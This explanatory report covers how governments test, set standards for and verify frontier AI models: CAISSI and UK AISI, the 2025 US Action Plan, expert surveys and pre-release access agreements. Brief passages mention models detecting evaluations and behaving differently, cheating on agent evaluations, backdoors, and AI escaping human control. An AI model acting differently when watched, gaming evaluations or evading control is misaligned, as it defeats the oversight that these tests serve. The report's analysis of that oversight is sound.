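# Government roles in AI security and safety evaluation, standards and verification

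## What governments test, set standards for and verify

In November 2023 the United Kingdom and the United States each announced a public institute to test advanced AI models, and several other governments followed. Public bodies now also write guidance on how to measure what AI models can do, and they have begun to check what developers and other states say about their own conduct. They focus mainly on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Private companies build most of these models, so officials depend on the companies for access and for much of what they know.

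### Evaluation, standards, verification and audit

People use these four words loosely. The differences are easiest to see in a single case, such as a new model that may be good at breaking into computer networks.

An evaluation is a planned measurement of what an AI system can do, tends to do or can be made to do. For example, engineers might put a model on a cyber range, a simulated network where attacks do no harm to real systems. They would give it ordinary hacking tools and a fixed budget, then count how often it reaches a target machine, such as in six runs out of ten.

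That figure means little to people who don't know how the engineers arrived at it, including whether the network had defenders and whether the model could start again after a failed attempt. A standard is an agreed written specification of how to do or measure something, voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A standard for hacking tests would let laboratories in London and Washington compare their results. Much of the groundwork is still in draft. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a draft on measuring "uplift", *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), to public comment until February 22, 2027. Uplift is the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US executive branch's new term for AI.) Two weeks before opening that draft to comment, NIST (2026) released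 a draft of a shared vocabulary for attacks on AI systems and the defenses against them, meant to inform later standards.

Verification means checking that a claim is true or a commitment has been kept, using evidence that the party who made it does not control. If a developer announces that it ran a hacking test before releasing a model, a verifier checks whether it ran the test at all, and whether it tested the released model or an earlier version. The developer's own summary cannot settle these questions, but a rerun by someone else or logs that the developer could not have altered might.

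In an audit, an outside party with access to non-public information verifies a developer's claims and practices. For example, if a developer had promised to restrict a model's hacking help to vetted users once the model succeeded in half its test runs, an auditor would read internal records, question staff and try the live product to find out whether the restriction was in place. Auditors can also check how the developer measured the success rate, but inside access matters most for checking whether the developer kept its promise, because outsiders can often repeat a test on a public model but cannot see managers' internal decisions to ignore the result.

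A developer can endorse a standard and never run the test it calls for, or run the test honestly and release the model despite a bad result. A government with excellent tests may therefore still know very little about how careful developers are.

### Why engineers and officials need each other

Engineers can say roughly how skilled a human would have to be to match a result of six in ten, and whether the model would do as well against a network with alert defenders. That doesn't tell them whether six in ten is too high, which depends on who will be able to use the model, how well hospitals and power companies protect themselves, and what the public loses if a useful product is delayed. Someone with authority has to set a capability threshold, the measured level of ability at which extra precautions or government involvement begin. The United States has set a classified threshold for cyber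 capabilities under Executive Order 14409. Officials also have to decide who may see the result, since a detailed report that warns defenders may also help attackers, and who may act on it, since the agency that did the measuring may have no power to do anything more.

A recent chemistry test had much the same division of labor. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 questions it developed with CAISSI, the US government's AI testing center. The questions concern "dual-use" chemistry, meaning knowledge that can be used for both good and harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on the questions. Accuracy was generally about 50%, and the best models reached about 67%. The models answered most questions even when they recognized them as potentially dual-use.

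The test results don't establish whether 67% is alarming. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government has to analyze the results and make the policy decisions. That division of work seems right, although Scale has a commercial reason to favor it because it hopes to build many more such tests. The government had also made a policy decision at the start, when it chose chemistry as the subject. Scale withheld the questions because models can learn a widely distributed test, and a high score is then weak evidence of ability.

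Policymakers can also back a technical measure before they know whether it will work. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of watermarks, hidden signals that mark content as AI-generated. Policymakers in several places took up the idea while it was still unclear whether existing methods could do what they wanted, or would keep working as AI improved. The paper uses the term "technical AI governance" for the analysis and tools that would solve such problems. This work can show where a government needs to step in, help it compare its options, or give it a means of enforcement it lacked.

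Rost (2026) observes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that oversight assumes overseers can evaluate what they oversee. But recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behavior, which is usually called evaluation awareness. An official who relies on a score therefore needs a technical judgment on whether the model would behave the same way outside the test, which the score alone does not supply.

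### The main public bodies

CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, helps industry write voluntary standards and assesses foreign models. America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave it some of this work. Documents from before October 2026 use the center's two earlier names.

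The Center for AI Standards and Innovation began as the US AI Safety Institute. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, said in March 2024 that it aimed to reduce the risks of models, with a focus on watermarks to tell synthetic content from real, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. The institute also worked with allied governments, and OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to cooperate with it on safety evaluations.

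On June 3, 2025, MeriTalk reported, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Its stated mission changed considerably. Under the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the center was to be industry's main point of contact in the government and to focus its tests on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It was also to compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in adversaries' systems, and argue abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation in the name of national security and said "these standards" would no longer limit innovators. In the next sentence, he promised that AI systems would remain secure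 to "our national security standards". Carvao (2025) found the language somewhat contradictory and saw a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. Testing, guidance and voluntary agreements with developers continued.

The 2026 change was mostly in wording. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an executive order on September 29 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and the executive branch now says "super intelligence" or "SI". The order sets no deadline for agencies and leaves documents already issued unchanged, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), and it defines super intelligence using the existing legal definition of AI. Dickey also concluded in *AI by any other name?* that legal definitions stay the same for now. The center had taken its present name by October 12, when Reuters used it in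 *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the June 2025 list of duties almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other notable difference is that the center now works with "NIST staff", where the earlier list named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the center's staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, so its place in government looks less settled than its mandate.

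The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organization inside central government. The government launched it as the AI Safety Institute around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025. It aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it tests frontier models, some of them before release.

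The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Developers must comply with the Act, whereas their agreements with CAISI are voluntary.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leaders agreed to form an international network linking the institutes of ten countries and the European Union, including Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and France. The United States hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco. The network has since dropped "safety" from its title as well, and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. NIST lists a set of key practices and open questions on measurement among the network's output.

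These bodies differ most in what they can do after a test. Rost classes UK AISI as "pre-deployment evaluation" and the AI Act as "comprehensive regulation". Rost takes three conditions for accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: someone can observe the conduct, demand a justification for it, and impose consequences. An institute that only tests meets the first condition. The US Food and Drug Administration, which Rost rates as strong on accountability, can recall a medical device or withdraw its authorization, but CAISSI's mandate contains no such power over a model.

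### Safety and security

The UK institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, while the US center and the international network dropped "safety" and chose other words. The meanings of the two terms are not entirely fixed. AI safety usually covers harm from AI systems by any route, while AI security, as engineers use the term, means protecting the system itself from attackers. For example, the theft of a model's parameters is a security breach, and a model wiping a company's files by mistake is a safety failure. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) makes roughly this distinction, listing cyberattacks on AI systems separately from harms that come from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

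Governments often use "security" to mean national security, which concerns what a hostile state, a criminal or a terrorist could do with a model's help, rather than the security of the model itself. CAISI's mandate includes both senses, as the center is to help improve "the security of AI systems" and evaluate capabilities "that may pose risks to national security".

Calling the risk "safety" or "security" makes little difference for the hacking model. If a stranger uses it to break into a bank, a safety researcher will call this misuse and a security official will call it a cyber threat, but both will want the same test. The label matters more for risks that involve no adversary. CAISI's mandate does not include ordinary malfunction among its examples of risk, and it mentions covert, malicious behavior by a model only in connection with adversaries' systems. The center's work is broader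 than these examples. It has published on cheating in evaluations of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), and NIST also lists its guidance on handling incidents during training and evaluation. An institute's name is therefore a poor guide to what it studies, though its mandate may still affect which work it can defend when money is short.

### Which tasks governments have taken on

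Reuel and colleagues give the most complete overview of the technical work. They divide it into six "capacities", which are things people need to be able to do to govern AI.

| Capacity | What it means | Examples of government work |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating AI systems, including their wider effects on society | Model tests by CAISSI and UK AISI, some of them joint |
| Access | Being able to interact with systems, their internals and related data at an acceptable cost to privacy | Voluntary agreements between CAISSI and developers |
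| Verification | Checking claims about a system's development, behavior, capabilities and safety | Supervision of developers under the EU's AI Act |
| Security | Protecting the parts of a system from unauthorized access, use or tampering | NIST's draft vocabulary of attacks and defenses |
| Operationalization | Turning principles, laws and goals into concrete procedures or standards | NIST's draft practices for measuring uplift |
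| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI development and use change, and with what effects | CAISSI's work on the adoption of foreign models and on international competition |

Each capacity can apply to four targets: data, computing power, models, and deployment (the use of a finished system in the world). For example, the hacking test is assessment of a model, and finding out where a company keeps its AI chips is verification of computing power. Reuel and colleagues say that the capacities overlap and do not cover everything. Their definition of "verification" is slightly broader than the one given above because it includes checks that developers make themselves.

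Governments have done the most work on assessment, mainly of models. CAISSI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and has since assessed others. It also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to support evaluations when the government buys AI. Operationalization comes next, with NIST regularly publishing guidance. Governments have done much less on verification, and CAISSI's mandate does not include checking whether developers did what they promised. One likely reason is that an institute needs only the developer's cooperation to test a model, while verification requires evidence outside the developer's control, which a voluntary agreement may not provide.

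The tools are also less mature. Reuel and colleagues describe many of those in their catalog as hypothetical and do not claim that anyone can build them. They also warn that the capacities can conflict. Giving many outsiders access to a model makes it harder to keep secure, and hardware that lets a government monitor the largest training projects could also let it spy on people who use the same chips for legitimate work. Other questions, such as which countries get a say in international decisions about AI, have no technical answer.

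## How national plans choose tasks and use expert advice

A government that wants to lead in AI or make it safer has to decide which office will do which job. In the United States, President Trump ordered an action plan in January 2025, officials took public comments until mid-March, and the White House published the plan in July. It contains about a hundred recommended actions, many of them assigned to specific agencies.

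### The request for public comment

The plan was meant to define the priority actions needed to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance", according to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*. NITRD, a federal office that coordinates computing research, published the request for comment on February 6, 2025 on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The White House (2025) listed academia, industry groups, companies, and state, local and tribal governments among those it wanted to hear from. NITRD posted 10,068 responses.

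Few of the responses came from organizations. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, used AI to extract the recommendations from every response and put them in a searchable database. IFP found that individuals sent 9,313 of the responses, leaving about 755 from organizations. Around 40% of the individuals gave either no name or an obvious pseudonym, and over 90% of their comments were extremely short.

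The organizations included most of the parties with a stake in federal AI policy. Just Security names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, several Washington think tanks, the Business Roundtable and a news publishers' association. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka studied the submissions from organizations, including large technology companies, venture capital firms, universities and civil society groups.

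The large number of individual comments is little evidence of their influence, since officials were not counting votes. An official drafting a task for an agency will find usable wording more easily in a think tank's 14-page submission than in an anonymous citizen's one-line comment. This favors organizations with policy staff, whatever the merit of their ideas. But an open request lets anyone check who took part, because the whole file is public.

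Officials could also use a comment more than once. NITRD (2025) opened a second request for comment in April to update the national strategic plan for AI research, and announced that it would consider the Action Plan responses again for that update. An idea missing from the Action Plan may therefore appear in another document.

### The July 2025 Action Plan

The plan has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Its actions are recommendations. Three executive orders released with it do bind federal agencies, as IAPP's *AI in every home* points out, but they deal with "woke AI" in government, permits for data centers and exports of American AI technology.

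The wording of each action shows how firmly it is assigned to an agency. Some actions begin "Led by" and name one agency, others name several agencies with no leader, and a few name none. The table below covers the tasks closest to testing, standards and verification, taken from the full text of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The White House wrote each task as a single job, but the last two columns separate the question an engineer would have to answer from the one an official would have to decide. CAISI is the 2025 name of the center now called CAISSI.

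| Task | Agency named | Technical part | Policy part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for agencies that test AI systems | NIST, including CAISI | Test methods that suit an agency's own work | How good a result must be before the agency uses the system |
| Better measurement of AI models | NIST, the Energy Department, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and other science agencies | Methods that give reliable, comparable results | Which methods and industries to fund first |
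| Research on interpretability, control and robustness | DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, with CAISI and NSF | Explaining a model's outputs, keeping it under control, making it withstand hostile inputs | Which military uses should wait for the results |
| Secure design: a standard on AI assurance for intelligence agencies | The Director of National Intelligence, consulting the Defense Department and CAISI | Showing that a system resists attacks such as poisoned training data | How much proof an agency needs before it relies on a system |
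| Standards for high-security data centers | The Defense Department, intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, including CAISI | Protection against the most capable state attackers | Which work must run in these centers |
| Incident response standards | NIST, including CAISI, with industry | Tools and procedures for response teams | Who takes charge, and when |
| A center for sharing AI threat information | The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), with CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office | Describing a threat so that others can recognize it | Who may receive the information |
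| National-security tests of frontier models | CAISI, with agencies expert in weapons and cyber risks | Measuring a model's help with cyberattacks and weapons | What to do about a dangerous result |
| Tests of adversaries' AI systems | CAISI, with national security agencies | Finding backdoors and other malicious behavior | Whether to restrict a system's use |
| Chip location | The Commerce Department, OSTP and the National Security Council, with industry | Whether a chip can give reliable evidence of where it is | Which chips and countries to cover |

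In most of these rows, the plan assigns only the technical part. For example, CAISI is to test frontier models for national security risks, but the White House did not specify what should happen if a model turned out to be dangerous.

The White House also assigned responsibility unevenly. It asked the Defense Department, the Energy Department, CAISI, DHS, NSF and "academic partners" to coordinate a hackathon in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems, but put none of them in charge. It named no agency to make sure that the private sector learns of known AI vulnerabilities. None of the tasks in the table has a deadline or a budget, though under a related action CAISI is to convene federal agencies and researchers at least twice a year to share what they have learned about evaluations. That is much easier to check than a task such as supporting "the development of the science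 of measuring and evaluating AI models".

Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, welcomed the sections on testing, interpretability and incident response on the day the plan came out, but cautioned that its value would depend on what agencies and later executive orders did with it. (Whether they carried out the tasks is a separate question, which comes up under staffing and funding.)

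### Following advice from submission to plan

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a nonpartisan research nonprofit, is a good test case because it published both its advice and its later opinion of the finished plan. It submitted its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) on March 14, the day before comments closed. In July, its researchers described what they liked about the plan and what they thought was missing.

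The closest match between IAPS's advice and the White House's plan is on chip location. In March, IAPS asked the government to have NIST work with industry on hardware features that could deter smuggling. It also asked for a feasibility study of "delay-based" location checks, which estimate how far away a chip is from how long it takes to respond to a signal, and a trial registry of chips at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency. In July, the White House told the Commerce Department, OSTP and the National Security Council to "explore" the use of location features on advanced chips. It left out the registry, NIST's leading role and the delay-based method. Onni Aarne, a consultant to IAPS, wrote that the institute had "championed" the idea and that he and a colleague had written the first full report on it in 2024. He also cited a bipartisan bill,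 the Chip Security Act, as a sign of interest in Congress, so officials could have got the idea from the bill instead.

The second case is weaker than it first looks. IAPS recommended a federal "AI Center of Excellence" inside NIST to evaluate models, develop standards and provide expertise to other agencies. The plan gives CAISI much the same work and, by IAPS's count, mentions it 17 times. But NIST already housed the US AI Safety Institute, which did some of this work. IAPS had also said that the government could restructure, re-house or replace that institute, so almost any outcome short of closing it would have fitted the advice. And the Commerce Secretary had announced CAISI in June, seven weeks before the plan. A keyword search would also match the phrase "AI Centers of Excellence" in the plan, but there it refers to places where companies and researchers can try out AI tools quickly.

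IAPS wanted classified briefings for AI developers and a pilot program to share information about cyber threats with them. The White House chose a DHS-led information-sharing center for critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies. It separately told defense, homeland security and intelligence agencies to help developers protect their work. Joe O'Brien of IAPS welcomed the center. His colleague Christopher Covino still listed "a comprehensive federal threat-sharing program" among the steps he hoped would follow, which suggests that IAPS did not think its request had been met.

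IAPS also proposed a council called REACT that could quickly bring experts together to assess a sudden AI threat. The plan has nothing like it, and Covino proposed it again in July. IAPS had also asked the government to restrict exports of Nvidia's H20 chip, but by the time the plan appeared, the administration had reversed its position and was defending sales of the chip to China.

A match of this kind shows that an idea was available to officials before they published the plan and that they wanted something similar, but not that they read the submission or that it changed anyone's mind. The submission carried a notice that the government could reuse its contents "without attribution", so the lack of a credit doesn't show whether officials used it. Better evidence would be an unusual detail that survived into the final text, a dated draft, or an official's own account of why the draft changed.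 The number of others who asked for the same thing also matters, and readers can look that up in IFP's database. Counting only the matches would overstate an adviser's influence. IAPS probably helped make chip location a respectable idea, mostly through work it published before the request for comment, but the case for the other two is weak.

### Gaps that reviewers named

The plan contains no system of independent assurance, such as regular audits of AI developers. IAPS had asked for federal guidance as a modest step toward one, to help companies open their systems to third-party testers, with rules that protect good-faith researchers from liability. None of the plan's actions does this. In July Oscar Delaney of IAPS called the plan "relatively light on transparency from domestic AI developers" and suggested legal protection for whistleblowers. Another IAPS researcher wanted outside experts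 to supplement the tests AI vendors run for the Defense Department.

The White House was stricter about biology. It recommended that all institutions with federal research funding buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and it asked for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Its plan makes no such demand of AI developers. One likely reason is that the government can attach conditions to its own grants but would probably need a law to make a private developer admit an auditor.

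IAPS's researchers named several other gaps:

- The first three executive orders covered the parts of the plan that promote AI, and none covered security. Jenny Marron, the institute's policy director, worried that agencies with shrinking budgets and staff would have to choose which tasks to drop.
- Congress had not written CAISI into law, so a later administration could close it.
- Nobody had the job of coordinating the federal response to an AI incident that hit several industries at once.
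- The plan dwells on the race with China and plays down a danger the two countries might share, AI systems that escape human control.

The Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank, was more pessimistic about voluntary arrangements. CNAS (2025) reported in November that expertise in advanced AI remained concentrated in a handful of companies. It expected the companies' voluntary promises to share information with the government to be insufficient as they had more to lose by being open. If so, a plan that relies on developers' goodwill will work worst at times when the government especially needs the information.

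### What the March 2026 framework added

On March 20, 2026, the White House released a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, written for Congress. It contains more than two dozen recommendations in seven sections, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026). DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists harm to children, energy prices near data centers, AI-enabled scams and national security among the framework's topics.

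The White House's recommendations added very little on testing. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, describes them as a non-binding list with no instructions for federal agencies. On frontier models, the White House recommended only that the appropriate agencies understand the possible national security issues and plan for them. CSET thought a proposal to give agencies the technical capacity to do this could win support from both parties.

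The framework could matter mainly because it would override state AI laws, which CSET considers its central purpose. The White House wanted to bar states from regulating AI development and from holding developers liable when other people use their models unlawfully. CSET inferred that the administration would prefer Congress to forbid such state rules without passing federal ones in their place. Depending on how Congress defined "development", this could remove state requirements for developers to test their models without replacing them.

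A bipartisan proposal in the House followed in June. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that it would also write existing federal programs into law. If CAISI were one of those programs, the proposal would partly fill the gap IAPS had found.

The March document is separate from the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that the White House finalized in August 2026. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not published the framework.

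By then the administration was also assigning AI security work by executive order, with less public input. Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes the 2026 order that led to the classified cyber benchmark. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which has a few dozen staff, reportedly wrote much of the order and has to be consulted at nearly every step. The experts involved were mostly officials, and their advice isn't public.

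### Surveys of researchers

An open request for comment leaves officials with thousands of suggestions in no particular order, which a survey can rank. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, listed 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security and asked specialists to rate the ones they knew. They invited 515 researchers, many of them lead authors of important papers in each area. Only 53, about one in ten, rated at least one area.

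Each respondent gave two ratings from 1 to 5. The importance rating measured how strongly they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability rating measured how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. The table shows the top six areas and one that scored low on tractability, with the number of ratings in brackets.

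| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
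| Tests of cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Access control and secure interfaces | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |

The exact order means very little. Three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If one had given it a 4, its score would have dropped to 19.83 and it would have come third. The result for hidden capabilities is more reliable because 16 people rated that area. The general pattern is also more reliable than any single rank. Six of the top ten areas concern better tests for dangerous capabilities, and the five areas with the most agreement all involve evaluation, monitoring or detection. Another 29 areas had too few ratings to rank.

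A government should also be careful when interpreting answers to the $10 million question. Respondents thought access control, supply chain security and the protection of model parameters were very important, but doubted that $10 million would achieve much in these areas. They may be good projects for a national government, which can spend far more than a charitable foundation. The high-security data centers in the Action Plan are one example.

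The survey's respondents were mainly technical researchers. Of the 43 who described their backgrounds, about half worked in academia and only one gave government as their main affiliation. About 84% were specialists in machine learning or computer science, and 7% in public policy. Respondents also chose which areas to rate, so enthusiasm for their own fields could have raised the scores. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge these limits and publish the number of ratings behind every score, so readers can see which scores are based on only a few ratings.

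IAPS's role further complicates comparing the survey with the Action Plan. IAPS led the survey, finished collecting answers ten days before it submitted its comments, and cited the forthcoming results in them to support its research priorities. Its advice and the survey are therefore not independent evidence of what experts think. The answers also date from early 2025, before much of the recent progress in AI agents, so a new survey might well produce a different ranking.

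### Advisers, committees and scientific panels

The United Kingdom relied on a single adviser. In July 2024 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped prepare the Bletchley Park summit, to write what became the AI Opportunities Action Plan. It came out in January 2025 with 50 recommendations, and the government published a reply to each. One was to support an AI assurance industry; the American plan has no such recommendation. A single adviser can produce a coherent plan quickly, and the written replies let readers trace each recommendation to a decision much more easily than in the US case. But the public can't see everyone Clifford spoke to or whose advice he turned down, and an investor's circle is likely to include more people who build and invest in AI companies than people who worry about the effects. Readers could check for this imbalance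 in his declared interests and any list of the people he consulted.

In China, National Technical Committee 260, which writes the country's cybersecurity standards, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The framework sorts risks into types and sets out technical and management measures to address them. Committees like this draw on state bodies, research institutes and companies, so the people who will have to apply the guidance help to write it. Independent critics and foreign developers have much less say. Readers can see which organizations took part and compare the two versions, but they can't tell from this which objections the committee rejected. The EU brought in a wider range of outside experts to draft the code of practice under its AI Act.

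International scientific reports have a different purpose from national plans. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which gathers the work of roughly a hundred experts. Some 30 governments and several international organizations nominate its advisory panel. The United Nations has set up its own scientific panel of 40 members, which released a preliminary report in July 2026 (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, 2026). Both groups assess the evidence and leave governments to decide what to do about it, so neither lists tasks and who is responsible for them. They draw on experts from more countries than a national plan does, but they depend mainly on published research, and company staff who know about unreleased models may be unable to share what they know. The references matter as well as the membership lists, since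 a panel from many countries can still rely on research from only a few.

### Comparing national arrangements

In a November 2026 study for the World Internet Conference, a China-based organization, Qiao and colleagues also tried to measure how well prepared countries are. The study covered 24 countries, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom. Two of the project's three leaders work in Beijing and the third at the University of Cambridge. Chinese companies and institutes are prominent among the contributors.

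The scoring starts with 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. The answers feed into 22 indicators, and each country gets a tier for each indicator, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D. Each tier has its own conditions, and a country receives the highest tier whose conditions it meets, rather than a tier based on total points. The researchers chose not to calculate an overall score or ranking, which is sensible given how different the indicators are. In their findings, "relatively stable arrangements" means tier S or A.

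| Indicator | Countries in tier S or A |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Independent verification and continuing review | More than 40% |
| Adversarial testing, system evaluation and safety audits | Fewer than 40% |
| Incident reporting and sharing of near misses | About a quarter |
| Risk mitigation and control of deployment | About a fifth |

The 13 high-income countries did better overall than the other 11. Only three of the 24 countries are in the lower-middle- or low-income group (Egypt, Ethiopia and India), so the results for that group are based on little data.

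The tier rules can produce odd results. On the indicator for laws, a country reaches tier A if its legislature has received an AI bill and a regulator has opened one investigation into an AI product. A country with a comprehensive AI law in force, but no investigation or penalty yet, gets only a B. The figure for independent verification is also generous, because a government can reach tier A with a voluntary testing scheme and one published result, even if nobody checks whether developers keep their promises. Readers should therefore check a tier's conditions before quoting it.

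Two of the 130 questions are directly about the use of advice: whether a government consults the public on AI policy, and whether it explains how it responded to the comments. The US clearly consulted the public, through a comment process that drew 10,068 responses, but the Action Plan's list of actions doesn't explain what officials did with them.

The comparison uses only public information up to August 31, 2026, and "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence. This puts governments that keep their arrangements secret at a disadvantage. The classified US threshold for cyber capabilities and the unpublished testing framework may be important parts of the American system, but they can count for little in this comparison.

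## Getting access to a model before its release

The Action Plan gave CAISI, as the US testing center was then called, the job of evaluating frontier models but no right to obtain them. Before a model's release, its developer usually has the only copy, and in the United States the developer decides whether government evaluators may test it and under what conditions. These conditions limit what a test can show, so the developer and the evaluators have to agree on them before testing starts.

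### What evaluators need from a developer

| Condition | Typical choices | What it lets evaluators find out |
|---|---|---|
| Version | An early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) or a nearly finished model | An early copy can reveal a problem while the developer still has time to fix it. A nearly finished one shows what users will get. |
| Safeguards | On, reduced or off | With safeguards off, what the model is able to do. With them on, how hard it is to misuse. |
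| Length of access | A few days to a month or more | More time allows longer tasks, repeated attempts and a second test after the developer makes changes. |
| Tools | Chat only, or also software, internet access and further training of the model | Chat shows what a model knows. Tools show what it can get done. |
| Setting | The developer's servers, the evaluators' own servers or a classified facility | In a classified facility, evaluators can use secret questions, such as ones about nuclear weapons. |
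| Confidentiality | Who may see the results, and whether evaluators may publish them | Nothing more about the model, but these terms determine who else learns of a danger. |

Safeguards probably affect an evaluation's result most. If a new model refuses every request to attack a computer network, evaluators know that its refusals held up against the prompts they tried, but not whether it could break in if someone got around those refusals. They can measure that ability directly with the safeguards off, but for an unreleased model they need the developer to remove them.

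It is easy to underestimate how long testing takes. If one attempt at a hard hacking task takes ten hours, and evaluators want ten attempts at each of 20 tasks, they need 2,000 hours of testing. A 30-day window has 720 hours, so they would have to run at least three attempts at once, even before allowing time to analyze the results or retest a model that the developer has changed. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, Rosen and O'Brien quoted their colleague Theo Bearman, who noted that some outside evaluators had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them.

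Where a model is tested matters most in weapons evaluations. An evaluator can't send a classified question about nuclear weapons to a company's ordinary servers, so the government has to leave the question out or test the model in a classified facility. If the developer sends a copy of the model there, it has to trust the government to protect one of its most valuable assets.

### The US testing agreements

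The US AI Safety Institute, as the center was then called, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements set out how NIST would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

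The center later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the Action Plan. A spokesperson called them "ongoing" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST's announcement doesn't include the old or new terms, so outsiders can't tell from it what changed.

On May 5, 2026, the center added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives more detail about how the tests work:

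- The center can test models before release and reassess them afterward.
- Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.
- Evaluators from other agencies may take part.
- The agreements support testing in classified environments.

By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. That total shows developers were cooperating regularly, but it is much weaker evidence of the tests' quality, because NIST didn't break it down by model or length of access, or say how many tests took place before release. Meta was not among the five companies with agreements.

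The center also needs other agencies' expertise. An AI engineer can count how often a model answers questions about nerve agents correctly, but may not know whether the answers would help anyone make one. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute therefore set up the TRAINS Taskforce (short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it also chaired. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members were:

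- the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government codes
- the Energy Department, along with ten national labs
- Homeland Security and its cyber defense agency, CISA
- the government's medical research agency, NIH

By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. Members lend the taskforce specialists and technical facilities, develop test methods together, and run joint exercises in which they try to get harmful help from a model. They also use TRAINS to give the center regular feedback on its evaluations. The NSA was therefore involved in model testing well before the summer of 2026, but as part of a group with a civilian chair.

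### Executive Order 14409

President Trump gave the NSA a much larger role on June 2, 2026, when he signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press reported that Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a system for reviewing frontier models. NIST is only one of the offices they have to consult.

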